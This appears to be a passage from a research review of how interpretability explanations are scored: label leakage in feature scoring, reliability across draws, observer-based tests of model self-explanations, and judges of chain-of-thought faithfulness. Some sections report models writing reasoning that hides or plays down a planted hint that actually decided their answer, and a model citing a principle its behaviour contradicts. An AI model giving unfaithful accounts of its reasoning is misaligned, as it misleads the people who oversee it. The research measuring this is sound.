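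Chen's simplest rule only counts the marked tokens and ignores the description. Across 500 features and 1,001 runs, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

The rule works because the software marks active and inactive excerpts differently. In active excerpts, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activity. An excerpt with activity of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero on the rest therefore gets one mark. In inactive excerpts, the software marks as many random tokens as the active excerpts have active tokens on average, including weakly active ones. If the active excerpt above is typical, each inactive excerpt gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can tell the two kinds apart by counting marks. In the real runs, inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

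The 0.969 score requires the number of marks in the inactive excerpts as an input, which a scorer would not know. Chen therefore tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run and outputs "yes" for any excerpt with fewer marks than the run's maximum. It scored 0.905. Because Chen had found this rule after seeing the data, it was then fixed in advance for a second test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs with features from a Gemma model, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, but 27 runs were too few to tell which was better.

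Simulation data has similar problems. Neuronpedia cuts its excerpts for GPT-2 so that the highest activity is usually on the middle token. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.73 without any description. OpenAI's data files for 400 neurons list the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts gives a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts.

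### Whether the cues change the results

A counting rule that outscores the language models does not show that they also rely on the number of marks. Chen tested this by giving each inactive excerpt the marks of an active one, so that the marks no longer distinguished the two. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, or chance. Llama 70B's score fell by only 0.001, so it had not been relying on the number of marks. A control by Paulo and colleagues supports this. Random descriptions got a median fuzzing score of 0.51, but a scorer that used only the marks would have scored well even with those descriptions.

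Other scorers may be more sensitive. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, while Llama's difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance. Scorers trained on such data are at greater risk. Chen trained a small model to predict activity on Neuronpedia's excerpts, and it scored 0.526 with descriptions and 0.438 without them, so most of its score did not depend on the descriptions.

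The results cast more doubt on the scores themselves than on how they rank the methods. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is not impressive when a rule that ignores the description gets 0.90, but Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong. In a test of 49 features, simulation scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on excerpts cut at random positions. Descriptions by GPT-4o mini scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo on both sets of excerpts, by 0.098 and 0.062, although the second difference could have been chance.

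Chen also rescored two autoencoders whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03. Removing the cue changed the gap between them by 0.004. This is only weak reassurance, because the rescoring did not reproduce the published order of the two autoencoders even with the original marks. It is also unclear how well the test on 49 features could have detected a changed ranking. Chen tried to check this by adding an artificial cue, but it raised the scores while hardly changing the order of the features, so there was little change for the test to detect.

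Chen recommends four changes:

- Mark inactive excerpts in the same way as active ones.
- Cut excerpts at random positions, so that the highest activity can fall anywhere.
- Report the best score that a rule can get without the description.
- For simulation, report separately how well the predictions distinguish tokens within the same excerpt.

The first two are the most useful because they remove cues instead of measuring them, and they take almost no extra work. Requiring a scorer to beat the best rule can be too strict if the cues remain. A scorer that ignored the marks and judged every description sensibly might still score 0.84, below the counting rule.

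Shuffling the descriptions between features is another inexpensive control. On excerpts cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. These drops show that both models were using the descriptions.

### Repeating the test

A score can also be unreliable because it changes when researchers repeat the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most comparisons. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

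- the collection of texts (four collections, including Wikipedia and computer code)
- the random draw of active excerpts (five draws)
- the model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used *purity*, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

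reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

It is 1 if each feature gets the same score in every repetition, and near 0 if a feature's scores vary as much between repetitions as scores vary between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
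|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some of the variation in scores between collections may be real, since a feature for legal terms might have little to do with computer code. But a new random draw should not affect the scores, and all four were unreliable when only the draw changed. Fuzzing was the most reliable of the four in that case, although Van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable throughout and call detection the most stable score overall.

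A stable average can hide changes in individual features' scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the features with the highest scores kept changing. The top tens from two draws shared about 0.3 features for simulation, 0.7 for purity, 0.9 for detection and 2.3 for fuzzing, compared with an average of 0.4 for two random selections of ten from the 239 features. Someone picking the ten best-described features would probably get a mostly different list from another draw.

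The descriptions changed little. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The wording of the descriptions therefore doesn't show whether their scores are stable.

For simulation, even the averages were unstable:

| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
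| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages cover 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus. If each feature's score varied independently, the averages would have standard errors of about 0.02. They vary far more than that between draws, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. The cause must be something shared by all the features in a draw, perhaps a random seed that picks excerpts from the same positions in every feature's list. This effect would largely cancel if two explanation methods were scored on the same draw, but it could easily reverse their ranking if they were scored on different ones.

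Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of autoencoder. The type accounted for at most 3% of the variance in scores in seven of eight cases, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. The rest came from the four parts of the procedure. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that use different procedures, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons within one paper, where both sides can use the same texts, draws and scorer.

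Even with a shared procedure, it may be unclear which of two similar models writes better descriptions. On Pythia, GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than Gemini Flash on simulation (0.753 and 0.740), but Gemini Flash scored higher by 0.005 or 0.006 on the other three measures. On Apertus, GPT-4o mini scored higher on all four.

### Why the two studies disagree about fuzzing

Fuzzing agreed best with human judgments in Paulo and colleagues' study, but van der Ben and colleagues found it the least stable score when the wording or the model writing the descriptions changed. One likely reason is that fuzzing barely beat chance (0.5) in the second study, with averages between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with a median of 0.76 in the first.

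When all the scores are close to chance, a reliability measure has little difference between features to detect. In the first study, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. In the second study, the standard deviation over the random draws on Pythia was about 0.045. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04 in both studies, the reliability would be 0.92 in the first and 0.21 in the second.

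The fuzzing tests also differed in where the wrong marks appeared. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their test as working within active excerpts, so the wrong marks are in the same texts as the right ones. In the other version, the wrong marks are easier to reject because they are in inactive excerpts, which usually have nothing to do with the description.

Scores are also less precise when they are based on fewer excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used 200 per feature for most of their comparisons, while van der Ben and colleagues used at most 20 for detection. If a scorer is right 76% of the time, the standard error is 0.03 with 200 excerpts and 0.10 with 20. A standard error of 0.10 is more than half the interquartile range of Paulo and colleagues' scores.

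A scorer that agrees with people may still give unstable scores. If both judge the same excerpts, an unusually easy selection raises both sets of scores, which can increase the agreement between them, and a new draw of excerpts would change both. The human ratings therefore suggest that the scorer judges descriptions much as people do, but not that its score would be the same on other excerpts.

Averaging several draws makes the scores more reliable. If the noise is independent between draws, the reliability of an average over K draws is

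K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single draw. With the values for Pythia, reaching 0.75 takes 6 draws for fuzzing (r = 0.35) and 14 for detection (r = 0.18). That would use up much of what these scores save compared with simulation, but simulation would need repeating too, and its reliability was so close to zero that no practical number of draws would be enough. Comparing the average scores of two explanation methods takes fewer repetitions than ranking individual features, because errors that are independent between features largely cancel in the average.

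## Scoring a model's explanations of itself with language models

When a language model gives reasons for its own answer, an observer can use those reasons to predict its other answers. If a model refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low, it will probably approve a similar applicant with a higher income. The predictive test works as follows:

1. Ask the target model a question, and record its answer and stated reasons.
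2. Choose a related question, such as the same loan application with a higher income.
3. Show an observer the original question, the target's answer and the related question. The observer predicts the target's answer to the related question.
4. Repeat step 3 with the stated reasons included.
5. Ask the target the related question and score both predictions.

The observer can be a person or another language model. Simulation scoring applies the same idea to a single internal feature, while here the observer predicts the whole model's answer. The score is

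gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 9/30 = 0.30, so the explanations reduced errors by 30%. If they corrected 13 wrong predictions and made 4 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 4 points. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.3 points.

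The baseline is essential because some models are easy to predict without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the normalised gain and applied it to 18 models. Observers who saw the explanations predicted Gemini 3 Flash best, with 82.4% accuracy, but it was also the most predictable model without them, at 74.6%. By normalised gain it ranks tenth, and Gemma 3 4B ranks first. However, normalising magnifies errors when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95%, a one-point error in the gain changes the normalised gain by 0.2.

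### What a language-model observer saves

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the test with both people and language models as observers. Human observers quickly become impractical as the number of predictions grows. Mayne and colleagues' observers made about 812,000 predictions, which would take people over 13,000 hours at one minute per prediction.

The target model still has to answer the related questions, which meant up to 7,000 extra answers from each model. These answers can be reused with any number of observers and for other explanations of the same original answers. But a single answer may be due to chance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and tested 5 to 15 edited versions for each behaviour, or 150 to 450 extra responses. A complete investigation cost $1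 to $2, including the agent that designed the edits.

### Gains for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets were tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees leaving their jobs. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Every question had two possible answers.

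For the six tabular datasets, the related questions were other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids edits that create implausible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, and still allows two features to change at once. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy averaged over five observers.

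| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |

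On average, explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37). The normalised gain was 0.43 on the diabetes data but only 0.06 on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−0.30).

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, the model swerved.

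The last column may overstate how often explanations mislead, because the observers might have been wrong without them too, and because some of the target's answers are random. An observer that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would still be wrong about 6% of the time, nearly as often as the 7.4% in the table. For Gemma 3 27B, such an observer would be wrong less than 3% of the time, so randomness explains less than half of the 6.2% in the table.

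### How the observer affects the gain

The size of the gain depends on the observer. The last two columns show how often each observer predicted a change when the target had kept its answer.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 | 38.8% | 20.4% |
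| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two strongest observers had the smallest gains, even after normalising, although they covered only about a sixth of the pairs. Gains from studies with different observers are therefore not comparable. The observers' rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's W (agreement among several rankings, from 0 to 1) of 0.75, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.69 between two observers. Averaging over several observers gives a more stable ranking.

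Explanations also made the observers expect fewer changes. This could raise accuracy even if the stated reasons were wrong, since any text defending the original answer might have the same effect. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, by 0.017 to 0.043 depending on the family.

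They interpret this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from another model still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Those explanations could often be correct, since different models may decide for similar reasons. Even so, a large gain does not show that an explanation came from knowledge of the target's own reasoning. Comparing a model's explanation of itself with another model's explanation is a stricter test than comparing it with no explanation.

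Explanations from other sources may not help a strong observer. Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that describe a model's internal activity and asked them to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change an unexpected behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each predicted no better with any of the tools than from the transcript alone.

### Observers that solve the task themselves

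An observer can ignore the explanation and answer the question from its own knowledge of the subject. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. But observers given only the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors.

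Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712. Subtracting the baseline removes credit for what the observer already knew, but it cannot show whether the observer would have done better by using the explanation.

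Instructions may not stop an observer from predicting the correct answer instead of the model's answer. The observer prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning that predicting the correct answer will not work. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told an observer to reproduce the classifier's output, its scores generally fell.

Another approach is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but explanations can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a fake method that explains Class_0 with the single word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such a baseline, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and using several observers. In their tests,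 three observers did slightly better with explanations, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse.

Prior knowledge can also change which explanation method scores highest. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model that wrote explanations without examining the classifiers scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. FAX, the paper's own method, tests each claim on the classifier before including it, and scored 0.70. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the explanations written without examining the classifiers fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

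### Judging the reasoning directly

A language model can also read a chain of thought and label it faithful or unfaithful, without predicting answers to related questions. Usually, the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, that changes the target model's answer. The judge model then decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared two judges with human labels on 100 such cases. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

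| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found an acknowledgement | 5 | 4 |
| Reported one that was not there | 9 | 1 |
| Missed one | 11 | 12 |
| Correctly found none | 75 | 83 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Precision (share of reported acknowledgements that are real) | 36% | 80% |
| Recall (share of real acknowledgements found) | 31% | 25% |

Accuracy is misleading here because only 16 of the 100 chains acknowledged the hint. A judge that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time, more often than gpt-oss-20b. The recall figures are also imprecise because they are based on just those 16 chains. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-20b's recall runs from about 14% to 56%.

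Low precision does not always distort the estimated rate. On this sample, gpt-oss-20b reported 14 acknowledgements, close to the true 16, because its false reports nearly balanced the ones it missed. GPT-4o reported only 5. But this balance depends on how common acknowledgements are:

estimated rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With gpt-oss-20b's false-positive rate of 9/84 and GPT-4o's of 1/84, the judges would report:

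| True rate | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 2% |
| 16% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 21% | 13% |

When acknowledgements are rare, most of the ones gpt-oss-20b flags are false. Both judges also shrink a 48-point difference between two models to about 10 points. If the false-positive rate differs between models, the ranking can reverse. Suppose model A acknowledges hints 20% of the time and model B 10%, but the judge's false-positive rate is 5% for A and 15% for B. If recall is 31% for both, the measured rates are 10% for A and 17% for B.

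Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b as the judge for their main results to avoid the cost of commercial models. They argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so their main concern was that the judge would miss acknowledgements of it. They repeated two behavioural tests using only reasoning chains that contained no words from the hint. The trends stayed the same, apart from small decreases in a few settings. This supports their argument, but it doesn't validate the judge's labels or its estimated rates.

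One of those tests replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. When Qwen 3 32B answered science questions with a hint that marked an option with black squares, the answer changed in 47 of the 65 cases where the judge had found no acknowledgement of the hint. When Llama 3.3 70B answered the same questions with the hint in the prompt's metadata, the answer changed in 1 of 471 such cases. The judge gave all these cases the same label, although the reasoning often affected Qwen's answers and almost never affected Llama's.

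### Changing the judge

Young (2026) shows in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that the disagreement between classifiers described earlier can also change how the models rank. The study covers 12 models, in cases where a hint had changed the answer. One judge searched for phrases that mention the hint, then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the share of each model's cases that each judge rated faithful, with the model's rank.

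| Target model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.90. With Sonnet as the reference, choosing the other judge's top model has a regret of 21.6 points.

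Much of the disagreement concerns reasoning that mentions a hint but plays down its influence. A model might note that the professor suggested B, then write that its own careful analysis also led to B. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but Sonnet does not. For hints of this kind, the first judge alone rated 883 cases as faithful, and Sonnet alone rated 2 as faithful.

Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with. But the hint had changed the answer in every case, so reasoning that presents it as incidental gives the wrong cause, which favours Sonnet's criterion. Running Sonnet on all the cases cost $48.99, so a second judge is affordable.

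### Agreement between judges

Researchers sometimes check a language model judge by comparing its labels with those of other judges. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had a language model label whether reasoning logically supports the final answer, and assessed its reliability by agreement between models. Agreement can show that the labels are consistent. But a model can take its answer from a hint and still write reasoning that supports it, and two judges that check only the logic would both miss this.

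Zaman and Srivastava's counts show that two judges can agree often and still miss most acknowledgements. The judges reported 14 and 5 acknowledgements in 100 cases, so they must have agreed on at least 81 cases. But they missed 11 and 12 of the 16 real acknowledgements, so both must have missed at least 7 of the same ones. An agreement score would count these shared errors as successes.

Researchers can test judges better with reasoning they have deliberately damaged, because they know where the errors are. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges this way. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most damaged chains (94.7%), but it also flagged 29.6% of undamaged ones. It was the worst of the three at locating the error, and o4-mini was the best.

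Behavioural tests can contradict even unanimous praise from a judge. Kim and colleagues also scored explanations of programs that play a survival game. A language model rated each explanation's quality. To score faithfulness, the model derived predictions from the explanation, and the researchers ran the program to check those predictions.

| Explanation method | Correct predictions | Informativeness rating | Relevance rating | Fluency rating |
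|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, claims untested | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a step to reflect on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| FAX (claims tested on the program) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The judge rated the raw tool output far below everything else, but its predictions were the second most accurate. The judge rated FAX and the version with untested claims almost equally, although that version's predictions were right less than half as often. The judge was not rating faithfulness, and each explanation was tested on different predictions, so an explanation with simpler claims may have had an easier test. Asking the language model to reflect on its own draft hardly improved the predictions, while testing the claims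 on the program more than doubled their accuracy.

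## Why a cheap score can rank explanation methods wrongly

A proxy score contains two kinds of error. Random error comes from the particular inputs, perturbations or training runs behind the measurement, and it shrinks as researchers add more of them. Bias is the error that remains however much data they use. For each explanation method,

proxy score = reference score + bias + random error

The ranking of methods A and B depends on the difference between their proxy scores:

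difference = (A's reference − B's reference) + (A's bias − B's bias) + random error

A bias that both methods share cancels. A proxy that scored every method 0.30 too high would still rank them correctly, given enough data.

### More inputs, more confidence in the wrong method

Suppose A leads B by 0.02 on the reference score, but the proxy's bias is 0.05 higher for B. With unlimited data, the proxy puts B ahead by 0.03. The reversal formula for random samples still works, with −0.03 in place of 0.02. If the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.20 across inputs, the chance of ranking B first is:

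| Inputs | No bias | Bias of 0.05 towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 68% |
| 100 | 16% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | over 99.99% |

With ten inputs, the biased proxy still ranks A first about a third of the time, by luck. With 1,000 inputs, it almost never does, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 0.018 to 0.042. That interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for random error, not for the proxy's bias.

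Bias reverses the ranking of two methods only if their biases differ by more than the true gap between them. So if the biases of all the methods lie within 0.05 of each other, then with enough data the proxy's top pick is at most 0.05 worse than the best method.

Many biases affect some explanation methods more than others. Gradient estimates of removal effects favour explanations that use gradients, and words chosen to fool EVAL-X raise only the score of the method that chooses them. In fuzzing tests, the number of marks gives away the answers, but this may harm rankings less because it could inflate every method's score by a similar amount.

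*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* shows that one detail of a test can affect two methods very differently. Its predictor adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature, and a score of 1 means a perfect match with the model. LIME scored 0.540 and SHAP 0.798. Rescaling each feature's effects to fit the model raised LIME to 0.762 but SHAP only to 0.823. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its importance scores towards zero, so omitting the rescaling lowers its test score by 0.22, compared with 0.03 for SHAP. This is a bias of about 0.2 against LIME for someone who only wants to know which features matter, but a fair penalty for someone who relies on the sizes of the importance scores.

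### Pooled correlations

Researchers often validate a proxy by correlating it with the reference over many datasets and models at once. This can make a useless proxy look good, or vice versa. The table gives made-up scores for three methods on two datasets, where higher is better in every column.

| Dataset | Method | Reference | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.84 | 0.80 | −7 |
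| Easy | B | 0.82 | 0.82 | −8 |
| Easy | C | 0.80 | 0.84 | −9 |
| Hard | A | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Hard | B | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Hard | C | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.09 |

Proxy P ranks the methods in reverse order on both datasets. Its pooled Spearman correlation with the reference is nevertheless 0.54, because both P and the reference score are higher on the easy dataset. Proxy Q ranks the methods correctly on both datasets, but its pooled correlation is −0.54 because its values are a hundred times larger on the easy dataset.

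Both effects appear in real data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares its score with faithfulness correlation, infidelity and sparseness. Sparseness measures how much an explanation concentrates importance in a few features. The last column compares the four explanation methods within a single combination of dataset, model and data split.

| Score | Pooled correlation | Average correlation within a combination |
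|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |

Someone choosing an explanation method already has a model and a dataset, so the relevant figures are in the last column. Within a single combination of model and dataset, faithfulness correlation and infidelity are about equally good proxies, although faithfulness correlation looks far better in the pooled figures. This is probably because infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output. The 13 datasets cover both classification, where outputs run from 0 to 1, and regression, where outputs have their own units, so infidelity can vary between datasets for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Sparseness is of no use for choosing between methods, even though its pooled correlation is extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻³⁵).

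With four methods, a correlation of 0.45 means the two scores order roughly 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The average covers 1,040 combinations, but these come from only 13 datasets, and the best method can depend on the dataset. On the real datasets, SHAP scored 0.096 higher than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction for each value of a feature. On five artificial datasets with independent features, partial dependence plots were slightly better every time, as the paper's theory predicts. It is therefore safest to validate a proxy on data similar to the data it will be used for.

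### When reference scores disagree

A proxy can also agree with one reference and contradict another. Shanklin and colleagues trace the differences between eight faithfulness criteria to three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the test uses
- the assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the test combines the results into one number

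Infidelity and faithfulness correlation, for example, can use the same altered inputs but differ in the other two choices.

In another constructed example, a model has four features, and three criteria each rank a different explanation first. The model's output is 20 on the full input, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two top-scored features as the explanation. Sufficiency has ERASER's original sign, so lower values are better.

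| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 do little without the others, so keeping only those two gives an output of 1. A proxy that reproduced comprehensiveness perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with sufficiency and −1 with infidelity.

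Criteria agree better than this in some real comparisons. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Several removal tests, including a version of sufficiency, agreed strongly with each other and with faithfulness correlation. Sensitivity-N, which compares the summed importance of random groups of features with the change in output, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with these tests. Infidelity and monotonicity were unrelated to the rest. Infidelity scores were the same for almost every method. Monotonicity, a yes-or-no check of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance, was nearly always "no".

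The strong agreement makes faithfulness correlation a useful proxy for removal tests in this setting. When the models classified whole documents, tests with random subsets took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per explanation, while tests that remove features in order of importance took about 3 seconds. When the models labelled every word, the tests with random subsets could use the same subsets for all the words in a document, and were about 200 times faster.

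However, the tests that agreed replaced features with the same fill-in values, which Saifullah and colleagues had chosen because they disturbed the models least. Their infidelity test added noise instead. Occlusion, which ranked as the most faithful method overall, also used those fill-in values to compute its explanations. This may have given it an advantage over methods that use gradients or attention.

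Changing the value that replaces removed pixels can greatly change how well two faithfulness tests agree. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested nine explanation methods and three dummy methods on image classifiers. On one classifier, they compared most-relevant-first removal with a graded version of monotonicity. When white replaced the removed pixels, Kendall's correlation was −0.67, so the tests ordered about 55 of the 66 pairs of methods in opposite ways. With random values from the image's own range, the correlation was −0.01.

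The same test can also rank explanation methods differently depending on the fill-in, which replaces the removed parts of the input. For both pixel removal and monotonicity, Stassin and colleagues found that the rankings from two different fill-ins sometimes had a correlation below 0.2. A version that removed whole patches of the image was much more stable, with correlations above 0.85. Across their models and datasets, no two faithfulness tests agreed consistently. Saifullah and colleagues may have found more agreement partly because they removed whole words and patches, and used only fill-ins that their models handled well.

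### Different questions or defective tests

Shanklin and colleagues argue that criteria disagree mainly because they measure different things. An importance score has no single precise meaning. It could mean that the output depends on a feature, that a few features are enough to produce the output, or that the output would change by a certain amount without the feature. Which meaning matters depends on what people use the explanation for.

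The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values credits each of the first two factors with 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

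Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone is not always better. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, and neither would appear on the notice. The choice of scoring method depends on whether the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal or help the applicant find errors. A lender who needs a proxy should first choose a reference that fits that purpose, then look for a way to approximate it with less computation.

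The other response is that some criteria are bad measures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tests this by damaging explanations, either by adding noise to each feature's effects or by shuffling those effects among the feature's values, so that the effect of being 20 years old might be assigned to age 60. The table shows how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. The noise level is relative to the normal variation in each feature's effects.

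| Score | Noise at 0.5 | Noise at 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Induced predictor | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |

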